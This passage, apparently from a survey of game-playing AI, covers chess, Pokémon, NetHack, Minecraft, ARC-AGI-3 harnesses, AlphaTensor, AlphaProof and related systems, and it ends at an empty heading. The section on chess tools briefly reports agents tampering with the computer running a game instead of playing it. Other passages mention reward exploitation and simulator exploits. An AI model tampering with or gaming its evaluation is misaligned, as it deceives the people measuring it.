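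3. In each of seven further rounds, the model suggested three moves in a position and explained the position that each would produce. Another language model merged these explanations into an analysis of the original position, and Queen trained on the result. Stockfish checked the moves.

The third stage resembles AlphaZero's training, with written explanations in place of move probabilities and values. It raised Queen's rating to 2,697, about 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median grandmaster on Lichess is rated 2,730 at fast chess, which is within the margin of error of Queen's rating. Queen earned its rating entirely in games against engines and has not played a match against grandmasters.

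To find out what each part contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues removed the Leela network or the board questions and tested the model after the second stage.

| Version | Rating | Puzzles with a sound first move |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,782 | 73.9% |
| A written list of the pieces instead of Leela's network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Leela's network, but no training on board questions | 514 | 1.3% |

The rating of 514 should be compared with 1,782, since neither reduced version went through the seven further rounds that brought Queen to 2,697. The 514 also seems to be the bottom of the scale rather than a measurement of strength, because another small chess model, C1-4B, received the same rating after losing all 32 of its games. The true drop in rating could therefore be larger than 1,268 points.

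Leela's network was necessary, but the language model also had to learn to interpret it. GPT-5.6 Sol's examples were less important. When the team replaced them with explanations built from templates and engine analysis, the model started at 2,115 and reached 2,497 after three rounds, compared with 2,346 for the original version at the same point. So most of the chess skill came from Leela and Stockfish, while SmolLM3 supplied the ability to write sentences.

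Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether Queen merely copies Leela's preferred move and makes up a reason for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, Queen chose Leela's preferred move only 46.2% of the time, which rules out simple copying in such positions. But choosing a different move there hardly affects the quality of play, and the test does not show how often Queen departs from Leela when only one move is good.

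Queen's explanations are weaker than its moves. On tactical puzzles, its first move was sound 91.6% of the time, against 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its whole predicted line was free of mistakes in only 68.8% of puzzles, against Gemini's 66.9%. After a sound first move, Queen continued without a mistake about 75% of the time and Gemini 81%, though Queen's figure includes puzzles where Gemini's first move was unsound. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the use of chess ideas in Queen's explanations at 2.76 out of 5 and in its own at 3.61. Sol may favour its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that Queen sometimes describes tactics that are not on the board.

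### Playing, calling an engine and writing a program

A language model's rating means little unless we know what software the model could use. A model that can run other programs could send every position to the chess engine Stockfish and copy its answer, so the rating would measure Stockfish's skill rather than the model's. Game Arena prevents this by giving models no tools. Queen doesn't call an engine during a game, but it contains a chess network and was trained on positions that Stockfish had checked.

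A model can also write a chess program and let the program play, which tests the model's programming. Alpha-beta search is widely documented, so a model that overlooks a two-move threat itself may still be able to write a program that finds it. The program plays without the model, costs almost nothing per move to run, and never makes an illegal move if its rules are correct. Some agents with access to the computer running a game have interfered with the game instead of playing it, so testers also need to check how an agent won.

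### Pokémon as a test of long play

In the Pokémon role-playing games, a player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and defeats a series of opponents. Few of the decisions are difficult, but finishing a game takes thousands, and the player has to remember which places to revisit and why. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so it needs notes to keep track of a long game.

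Early harnesses gave models a lot of help. *Claude Plays Pokemon* describes a harness in which Anthropic's Claude repeatedly looked at the game, acted and saved what it had learned in a knowledge base. The prompt reminded Claude not to trust its own knowledge of the game. In *Research Notes*, a developer who ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red reports that the models were very bad at interpreting the screen. The developer considered giving a second copy of Claude a map and having it only provide directions, partly to avoid spending about $1,500 on 50,000 steps to get through one cave. A model that finishes a game with that kind of help has not done all of the screen reading and navigation itself.

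Completion speeds are also hard to compare, because hours depend on how quickly the model responds and steps depend on how much it can do in one turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, and GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps. Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, also finished a Pokémon game, according to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*. A reader pointed out in a comment that the model's harness let it queue longer sequences of button presses than earlier versions could. Ten presses might count as one step for Opus 4.7 and several for an older model, so its lower step count does not prove it took a shorter route.

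Anthropic said that its next model, Claude Fable 5, finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, using only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Hu, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, repeated the set-up, read the model's reasoning and concluded that the result was real. But Hu also found that the model wrote down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game first showed it, so it had evidently learned from written guides to the game. The run is good evidence that Fable 5 could interpret the screen and keep playing for a long time, but weaker evidence that it could find its way through an unknown world.

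Hu then gave Fable 5 a blank page for its notes and no advice on how many buttons to press at a time. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that the model made 2,000 decisions in 7 hours and 11 minutes and cost $93.87, or about 13 seconds and 5 cents per decision. It progressed faster than in Hu's FireRed run, so it could manage without such guidance. However, it remembered guides to Sapphire as completely as guides to FireRed, so this run could not show whether it was exploring or recalling the guides either.

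In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu estimates that half of Fable 5's fluency in FireRed comes from memorised guides, but did not measure it. For a fairer test, Hu ran the same model and harness on Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game whose map the model was unlikely to have memorised. The model could still use what it knew about Pokémon battles and menus. Games with new rules as well as new maps, such as those in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, remove more of that advantage.

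## Open-ended and unfamiliar games: NetHack, Minecraft and ARC-AGI-3

Fable 5 had a known goal from the start of Pokémon. Other games require the player to discover the rules, choose a goal or survive thousands of turns with only one life. NetHack, Minecraft and the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 combine these difficulties in different ways.

### Sparse reward and permanent death

A game has sparse reward when a program rarely gets any sign that it is doing well. Suppose a player scores a point only after 20 correct key presses in a row, with four keys to choose from each time. A program that presses keys at random will succeed about once in 4²⁰ (1.1 trillion) attempts. Every other attempt scores zero, so reinforcement learning has no signal to separate good actions from bad ones. In Go, self-play avoids this problem because even a game between two random players has a winner.

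Programmers can add rewards for intermediate steps, as OpenAI did for Dota 2, but a program may then collect those rewards and ignore the goal. Programmers can also reward the program for reaching situations it has not seen before, or train it first on examples of human play.

Permanent death makes long games even harder. A player who has a 99.9% chance of surviving each turn will survive 10,000 turns only about once in 22,000 games. At 99.99% per turn, the chance of surviving all 10,000 turns rises to 37%. If the game also generates new levels each time, the player cannot improve these odds by memorising a safe route.

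### NetHack

NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, has all these features. The player must find an amulet deep in a randomly generated dungeon, carry it back up and offer it to a god. This usually takes tens of thousands of turns, and a player whose character dies must start a new game.

*Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that hand-written bots took the top three places in a 144-day competition with 631 submissions. The best bot's median score was nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category, which itself relied heavily on hand-written methods. Learned agents still improved almost fivefold on the organisers' baseline from the previous year.

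The winner, AutoAscend, selects among hand-written strategies by priority, according to *LuckyMera* (2023). So a rule for escaping danger can interrupt a rule for exploring. Its programmers supplied knowledge that a learned agent would have to acquire by dying many times.

In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) tried to transfer this knowledge to a neural network. They modified AutoAscend to record which strategy it was following, then trained a network on its games. The agent beat earlier purely neural agents by 127% in median score when it learned only from recorded games, and by 25% when it also learned by playing. But larger networks and more data alone were not enough to match the best bots or human players.

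These scores are NetHack's own points, which players earn by doing things like killing monsters and going deeper into the dungeon. A cautious bot can collect many points without coming close to winning. *BALROG* (2024), a test of language models on six games, introduced a measure that uses records of human NetHack games to estimate how likely a player is to win after reaching a given dungeon level and experience level. The best model in the original test, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged about 1.5% on this measure. Models did worse when they also received images of the game.

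None of these learned agents finished NetHack. A hand-written program called BotHack did, but according to *LuckyMera* it relied mostly on an exploit that no longer works. The BALROG result is from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook with exercises on BALROG, still warns students not to expect a high score on NetHack.

Newer models have finished shorter games with some of the same features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which death ends the run. The game came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it could not have memorised a guide. The model may still have known the original Slay the Spire, and a run takes far fewer decisions than a winning game of NetHack.

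### Four routes to a diamond in Minecraft

Minecraft places the player in a newly generated world of blocks with no instructions. Researchers often set the goal of obtaining a diamond. The player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, smelt iron for a third, and then find a diamond deep underground. A player that acts at random almost never completes this sequence.

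OpenAI's VPT (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) learned from online Minecraft videos, which don't record the player's key presses and mouse movements. The team paid people to play while software recorded both. A network learned from about 2,000 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it, then labelled 70,000 hours of online video. A second network learned to imitate the labelled play. After reinforcement learning with rewards for items on the way to a diamond, it obtained a diamond in about 20% of ten-minute games. The same reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing when it started from a network with random weights.

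DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) used no human examples. Like MuZero, it learned to predict the results of its actions, but instead of using the predictions for search, it trained on predicted sequences of play. It received one point for each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond. It eventually found diamonds, though the team had simplified the controls and made blocks break faster. A successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and trained only on recordings of human play, with no practice in the real game. It obtained a diamond in fewer than one in a hundred test games.

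Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write short programs for tasks such as mining iron. If a program failed, Voyager sent GPT-4 the error so it could revise the code. Programs that worked were saved in a library for use in later programs. GPT-4 also proposed the next task. Voyager made diamond tools in one of three runs. However, it received the state of the world as text and used ready-made commands for walking and mining, so it avoided much of what VPT had to learn.

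DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) is built on the Gemini language model and was trained in several commercial 3D games. It sees only the screen, uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, and follows spoken or written instructions. DeepMind tested it in a research version of Minecraft that it had not trained on, where it carried out more instructions than its predecessor. The tasks were short, so the results can't be compared with how often the other systems obtained diamonds.

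| System | Main source of skill | Controls | Diamond result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | human video, then rewards | mouse and keyboard | about 20% of ten-minute games |
| DreamerV3 | practice in a learned model | simplified | found diamonds without human examples |
| Voyager | GPT-4's knowledge and saved programs | ready-made commands | diamond tools in one of three runs |
| SIMA 2 | Gemini and training in other games | mouse and keyboard | none reported |

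The four methods used different controls and time limits, so these results can't be used to rank them. VPT gets around sparse reward by imitating people, and Dreamer does so by receiving a reward for each milestone. Voyager shows that a model can avoid most of the exploration if its training data already explains how to play.

Obtaining a diamond in Minecraft is a defined task because a program can check the agent's inventory for one. Open-ended play has no such test. A person might build a castle, breed sheep or design a railway, and can change plans halfway through. Researchers can count how many kinds of items an agent discovers, as Wang and colleagues did for Voyager, but an agent could raise that number by making items it has no use for. Judging whether a castle is worth building requires a person's opinion, or a model trained to predict one.

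### An unexplained game from ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed goals, but the player has to discover them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 original games, 25 of them public. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use a few keys or click on a cell. The games contain no words or numbers and require no knowledge of the world beyond basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity.

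In ls20, one of ARC-AGI-3's public games, the player moves a small block through a maze. A symbol in the corner of the screen changes when the block crosses certain squares, and the exit opens only if this symbol matches the one at the exit. Moving uses energy, and the player loses one of three lives when it runs out. The player gets no explanation of these rules. A player choosing actions at random has a 1 in 355 chance of completing the first level, which serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine the rules in harder ways.

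ARC-AGI-3's designers excluded any game that fewer than two of ten first-time players could finish. The claim that "humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Scoring efficiency against people

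The score depends on how many actions the player takes, because fewer actions suggest that the player worked out the rules instead of trying everything. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / program's actions)²

where the human figure comes from a better-than-median tester among those who completed the level, such as the third best of five. A small bonus applies for using fewer actions than this person. A program that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking between moves costs nothing.

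Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a program matches the human on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck, its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

To save money, the testers stop a program once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as the median human. This has little effect on scores, because finishing the level at that point would earn about 4%.

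### From 0.50% to 99.9%

Scores on the semi-private games, which only the organisers can run, rose quickly in 2026.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

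The first scores depend on the version of the rules. At launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April revision of the paper lists 0.50% for Opus, and by then the human baseline had changed from the second-best player to a less demanding one. This change could explain part of the increase, but its effect is far too small to explain the later gains.

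ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. The table below gives the score and approximate total cost at three settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
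|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

### Why the two harnesses give different results

The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses old parts of the conversation into a summary, a step called compaction.

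OpenAI had already found how much this matters with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit fits at most 42 frames. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

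Lost reasoning may not be the main cause of Astra's lower score without the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none. If that setting leaves little private reasoning to preserve, better access to the game's history probably accounts for much of the gain.

Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% therefore exaggerates the improvement between models. It is fairer to compare Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, since both come from the Standard harness. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol is not comparable with Opus 5's 30.16%, because it comes from the public games. The paper describes those games as easier, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the others, which is more consistent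 with the paper's description.

A higher score from a better memory is still a real result, because a person playing these games also remembers earlier moves and neither of OpenAI's settings contains information about the games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard score is better for comparing models, and the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a user would get.

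### How far the results generalise

Results from harnesses built for particular games can be misleading. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that the models could read the grid well enough but lacked a strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues the opposite in its subtitle, *Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3*. Both could be right about different games, since a model that reads one layout correctly may misread another.

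Developers may also have trained newer models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It listed the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules unusually. These results are consistent with training on similar games but do not prove it. The same question applies to Astra's results.

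Astra used actions efficiently, but its best run cost about $340 per game, if it covered all 55 semi-private games once. The human testers received roughly $13 to $21 per game attempted. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major advance but does not claim it is artificial general intelligence, because the games are short and predictable and have definite goals. A player can also restart a level after a mistake, which NetHack does not allow.

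## From games to mathematics, science and engineering

Many problems in mathematics, science and engineering lack the exact rules and definite goal that even ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar puzzles have. Researchers usually have to turn such a problem into a game before they can apply game-playing methods to it.

### What a board game supplies

Five properties of board games make it practical to train a program through self-play.

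- Exact rules: the program can work out the position after any move without error, so its search never examines a position that could not arise.
- Cheap repetition: a program can play millions of games, and losing them costs only computing time.
- An automatic and correct score: the rules determine who won, and the program cannot argue with the result or fake it.
- A fixed set of moves: Go has at most 362 choices per turn, including a pass, so a policy can give each one a probability.
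- An opponent that improves with the learner: a program wins about half its games against a copy of itself, however strong it becomes. Against a fixed opponent it would eventually win every game and have little left to learn.

Researchers can sometimes supply a missing property. For example, they can replace a slow experiment with a simulator, but the program may then learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

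### AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication as a game

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, especially when they run neural networks. Each number in the result is a sum of products. For two 2 × 2 matrices A and B, the top left number is

c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁

Calculating the four numbers in the result this way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, though it needs more additions. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, and multiplying blocks takes much longer than adding them. Using Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

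DeepMind's AlphaTensor searches for such methods by playing a one-player game. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) sets up the game as follows.

1. The state is a three-dimensional grid of numbers that records which products belong in which part of the result. For 2 × 2 matrices it has 64 cells. Eight contain a 1, including the cell for a₁₁, b₁₁ and c₁₁, and the rest contain 0.
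2. A move is one multiplication. The player chooses a combination of entries from A, a combination from B, and the parts of the result that will use their product. The program subtracts the corresponding pattern from the grid.
3. Each move costs one point. A player who runs out of moves pays a further penalty, based on how many more multiplications the remaining grid could require.
4. The game ends when every cell is zero. The moves then form a correct method for multiplying any two matrices of that size.

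The ordinary method clears one cell per move and finishes in eight moves. Strassen's method includes the product (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), which contributes to c₁₁ and c₂₂. Playing this move first clears two cells but changes six others from 0 to −1, leaving twelve non-zero cells instead of eight. Six more moves can still clear them all. A program that judged positions by counting non-zero cells would reject the move, so it needs a better value function.

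AlphaTensor learns a single-player game with AlphaZero's method, which Fawzi's team had to adapt because the game has so many moves. For 4 × 4 matrices of zeros and ones, a move consists of three lists of 16 digits, which allows 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) combinations. The network therefore generates a sample of moves instead of rating them all. Because no opponent can block the best outcome, the search can also favour moves that might lead to an exceptional result over moves with good average results.

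Finding the moves that clear a given grid is hard, but anyone can choose moves at random and add up their patterns to make a grid that those moves clear. The team also used this shortcut, which Go does not offer, to make five million solved examples. Training on both these examples and the real problem worked much better than training on either alone.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. A program that applies the method recursively, through six levels, to multiply 4,096 × 4,096 matrices needs 22% fewer multiplications than with Strassen's method. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

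Communications of the ACM called the results more theoretical than practical at that point. Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program, because additions and moving data also take time. Fawzi and colleagues therefore tried rewarding measured speed on a GPU and on a TPU. Each resulting method beat Strassen's on the chip it was designed for but did less well on the other.

### What people improved afterwards

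AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 using 96 multiplications, down from the previous best of 98. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) soon reduced this to 95 with random changes and no neural network.

Their search starts with a method that already works and repeatedly rearranges pairs of its products. Suppose the method multiplies x by y and adds the result to p, then multiplies x by z and adds the result to q. The program can change it to multiply x by (y + z) and add the result to p, then multiply x by z, add the result to q and subtract it from p. This changes neither the totals nor the number of multiplications. After many such changes, two products may share a factor and contribute to the same part of the result. The program can then merge x × y and x × z into x × (y + z), which saves a multiplication.

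This approach matched the best known results for every combination of sizes up to five, including AlphaTensor's 47. By September 2026 it also held the records modulo 2 for 5 × 5, 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 matrices. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) reduced the 7 × 7 record from 248 to 245 with a program that makes over a billion changes per second on one GPU. AlphaTensor showed that the old records could be beaten and drew attention to the problem, but beating them did not require learning to play the game.

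Progress on 4 × 4 matrices came from several methods.

| Year | Multiplications | Where the method works | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 49 | all ordinary arithmetic | Strassen's method, used twice |
| 2022 | 47 | modulo 2 only | AlphaTensor |
| 2025 | 48 | complex numbers | AlphaEvolve |
| 2025 | 48 | any arithmetic that allows halving | mathematicians' adaptation of AlphaEvolve's method |

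The last result, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), made the method usable for ordinary numbers but needed 315 additions and other simple operations. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues cut these to 204 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026). According to their formulas, the new method would need fewer total operations than a standard version of Strassen's once the matrices have about a million rows. With 315 operations, that point would have come at around 10¹⁷ rows. Versions that first convert the matrices into another form need even fewer operations.

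### AlphaProof and the Lean proof checker

Checking a mathematical proof normally takes an expert reader, but Lean, a proof assistant, can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. This provides an automatic score. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving theorems in Lean as a game.

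The state consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command such as "simplify this expression" or "prove the two halves separately". Lean carries it out or rejects it. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, which steers AlphaProof toward short proofs.

When a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof has to prove every part, whereas a chess player needs only one good move each turn. If one part takes three more tactics and the other takes seven, AlphaProof values the position at −7, for the longer part, rather than −10, for the total. This encourages it to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

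AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains. DeepMind first trained it on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. It then learned from its own attempts, much as AlphaZero does. Mathematics has no single starting position like Go's empty board from which all problems arise, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems into Lean, producing around 80 million formal versions.

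Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still learn from them. For example, if a translation leaves out the condition that a number is positive, the statement may become false, and AlphaProof can practise by disproving it. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days.

AlphaProof can also keep training on a very hard problem after receiving it. A language model writes many variations of the problem, such as simpler cases, and AlphaProof trains on them before returning to the original. The table gives its results on past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

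| Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved only about 10 to 12 more problems in every hundred when it searched 360 times as long. It solved more with extra training, but that took far more computation still. With the most training, it solved about three-quarters of the IMO problems in number theory but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

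At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Google DeepMind (2024) said no AI system had reached that level before.

AlphaProof worked under easier conditions than the contestants in some ways. It spent two to three days on each problem it solved, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six. Experts also translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, another language model suggested hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Lean checked the proofs, so their correctness is not in doubt.

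### AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve: searching for programs

DeepMind's AlphaDev, introduced in 2023, used a similar game to find faster sorting programs. The state of the game is the program written so far and its effect on the computer's memory. Each move adds one basic processor instruction, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how short or fast it is. Five different numbers have only 120 possible orders, so a computer can test a program that sorts five numbers on all of them.

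AlphaDev found a program that sorts three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18, and one that sorts five with 42 instead of 46. Developers added its programs to a widely used C++ library. DeepMind reported that short lists were sorted up to 70% faster, but lists of more than 250,000 items only about 1.7% faster, because sorting short groups is a small part of sorting a long list.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve as an evolutionary search over programs. A language model takes some of the best programs so far and writes modified versions. A separate program, the evaluator, runs and scores each one. The search keeps the best programs and repeats the cycle. AlphaEvolve does not use self-play, and the language model does not learn from the results.

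Suppose a mathematician wants to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a four-sided loop. The evaluator can count the lines and subtract a penalty for each forbidden shape. An ordinary search would add or remove one line at a time. AlphaEvolve instead changes a program that draws the lines, because a short program may describe the best arrangement even when a search through individual lines would miss it. It can also evolve a program that searches for arrangements. If each search program runs for 100 seconds, one slow call to the language model can lead to millions of quick attempts.

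Georgiev's team tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. For one problem, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a language model called Deep Think proved that it was correct, and AlphaProof turned the argument into a proof that Lean could check. Terence Tao, a member of the team, wrote two papers inspired by AlphaEvolve's constructions.

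AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements to a solution raise its score a little, and sometimes struggles when they do not. Its results also depend on who writes the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts in various subjects spent many months finding which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts are plausible, since a well-studied mathematical problem often comes with a definition of success, while an expert starting a new scientific problem may have to work one out.

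The evaluator can also measure practical results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for research, lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster computer code among AlphaEvolve's uses. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source program that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the approach does not depend on DeepMind's models.

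### Which mathematical successes use game-style search

In 2025 an advanced version of DeepMind's Deep Think and an OpenAI model each reached a gold-medal score at the IMO. Both wrote proofs in ordinary language that people graded. Neither company described a search like AlphaProof's, in which a program tries formal steps, checks each one and uses a value function to decide which line to extend.

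| System | Search | Does it learn from its own attempts? | How its answers are checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Monte Carlo tree search | yes | exact arithmetic |
| AlphaProof | tree search over proof steps | yes | Lean |
| AlphaGeometry | a language model suggests extra points and lines | no | a program that makes logical deductions |
| AlphaEvolve | evolution of programs | no | an evaluator written for the problem |
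| Deep Think and OpenAI's model at the 2025 IMO | written reasoning, with no published game tree | yes, in training | human graders |

The 2025 models share some methods with game-playing programs. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, and Deep Think considers several solutions in parallel. But the models have no opponent, and their text does not have to follow rules that a program can check at each step. Their success shows that a system can solve olympiad problems without turning each proof into a formal game, though someone must then check the result.

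### Plasma control, chip placement and AlphaFold

Dharna and colleagues mention plasma control and chip design as further uses of reinforcement learning outside games. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center published the plasma work in 2022. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold plasma, a gas hot enough for nuclear fusion, away from its walls. The researchers trained a network in a simulator to control the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne. The network then adjusted the coils 10,000 times a second in the real machine, holding the plasma in several shapes and briefly keeping two separate plasmas in place.

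The network could practise many times in the simulator, but the simulator did not reproduce the physics exactly, so the team trained the network to avoid conditions in which the simulator was unreliable. People also chose the target shape and how much each type of error should count. This worked because instruments could confirm whether the real plasma had the required shape. The experiment tested only whether the network could hold a plasma steady, which is one part of making fusion power.

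Chip placement looks more like a board game. A program places the large components of a computer chip on a grid, one at a time, and then receives a score. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their program took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers. Google has since used the method on several generations of its own chips.

Other researchers dispute that the method is better than existing ones. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt it and found that a commercial tool and an older technique called simulated annealing usually did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had skipped the method's preliminary training on other chips and used much less computation. That objection is serious because the program is meant to learn from earlier chips. But outsiders cannot repeat the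 original tests on Google's chips because the designs are not public.

The score is also in dispute. Calculating a finished chip's speed and power use after every attempt would take too long, so Google's program learned from quick estimates of wire length and crowding. Kahng's group found that these estimates predicted the finished chip's quality poorly, so a program can get better at the placement game without producing a better chip.

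AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, work that earned Demis Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, Hassabis included it in a 2026 retrospective on what had followed AlphaGo. But AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had measured in experiments, and it did not use self-play. Its success is therefore evidence that neural networks can work well when trained on good data, not that game-playing methods transfer to biology.

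| System | Exact rules | Cheap repetition | Trustworthy score | Fixed set of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | yes | yes | yes, for the number of multiplications | yes, but often trillions |
| AlphaProof | yes | yes, though searches are long | yes, once the problem is in Lean | no, any text |
| AlphaDev | yes | yes | yes for correctness, roughly for speed | yes |
| AlphaEvolve | depends on the problem | depends on the evaluator | only for what the evaluator measures | no, any program |
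| Plasma control | approximate | only in simulation | yes, for the chosen shape | no, continuous voltages |
| Chip placement | yes, for the grid | yes, with quick estimates | disputed | yes |

None of these systems has an opponent that improves as it does. AlphaProof needed millions of problems, and variations on the hard ones, to practice at a suitable level. A language model might instead set its own problems and make them harder as it improves.

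### Self-play for language models

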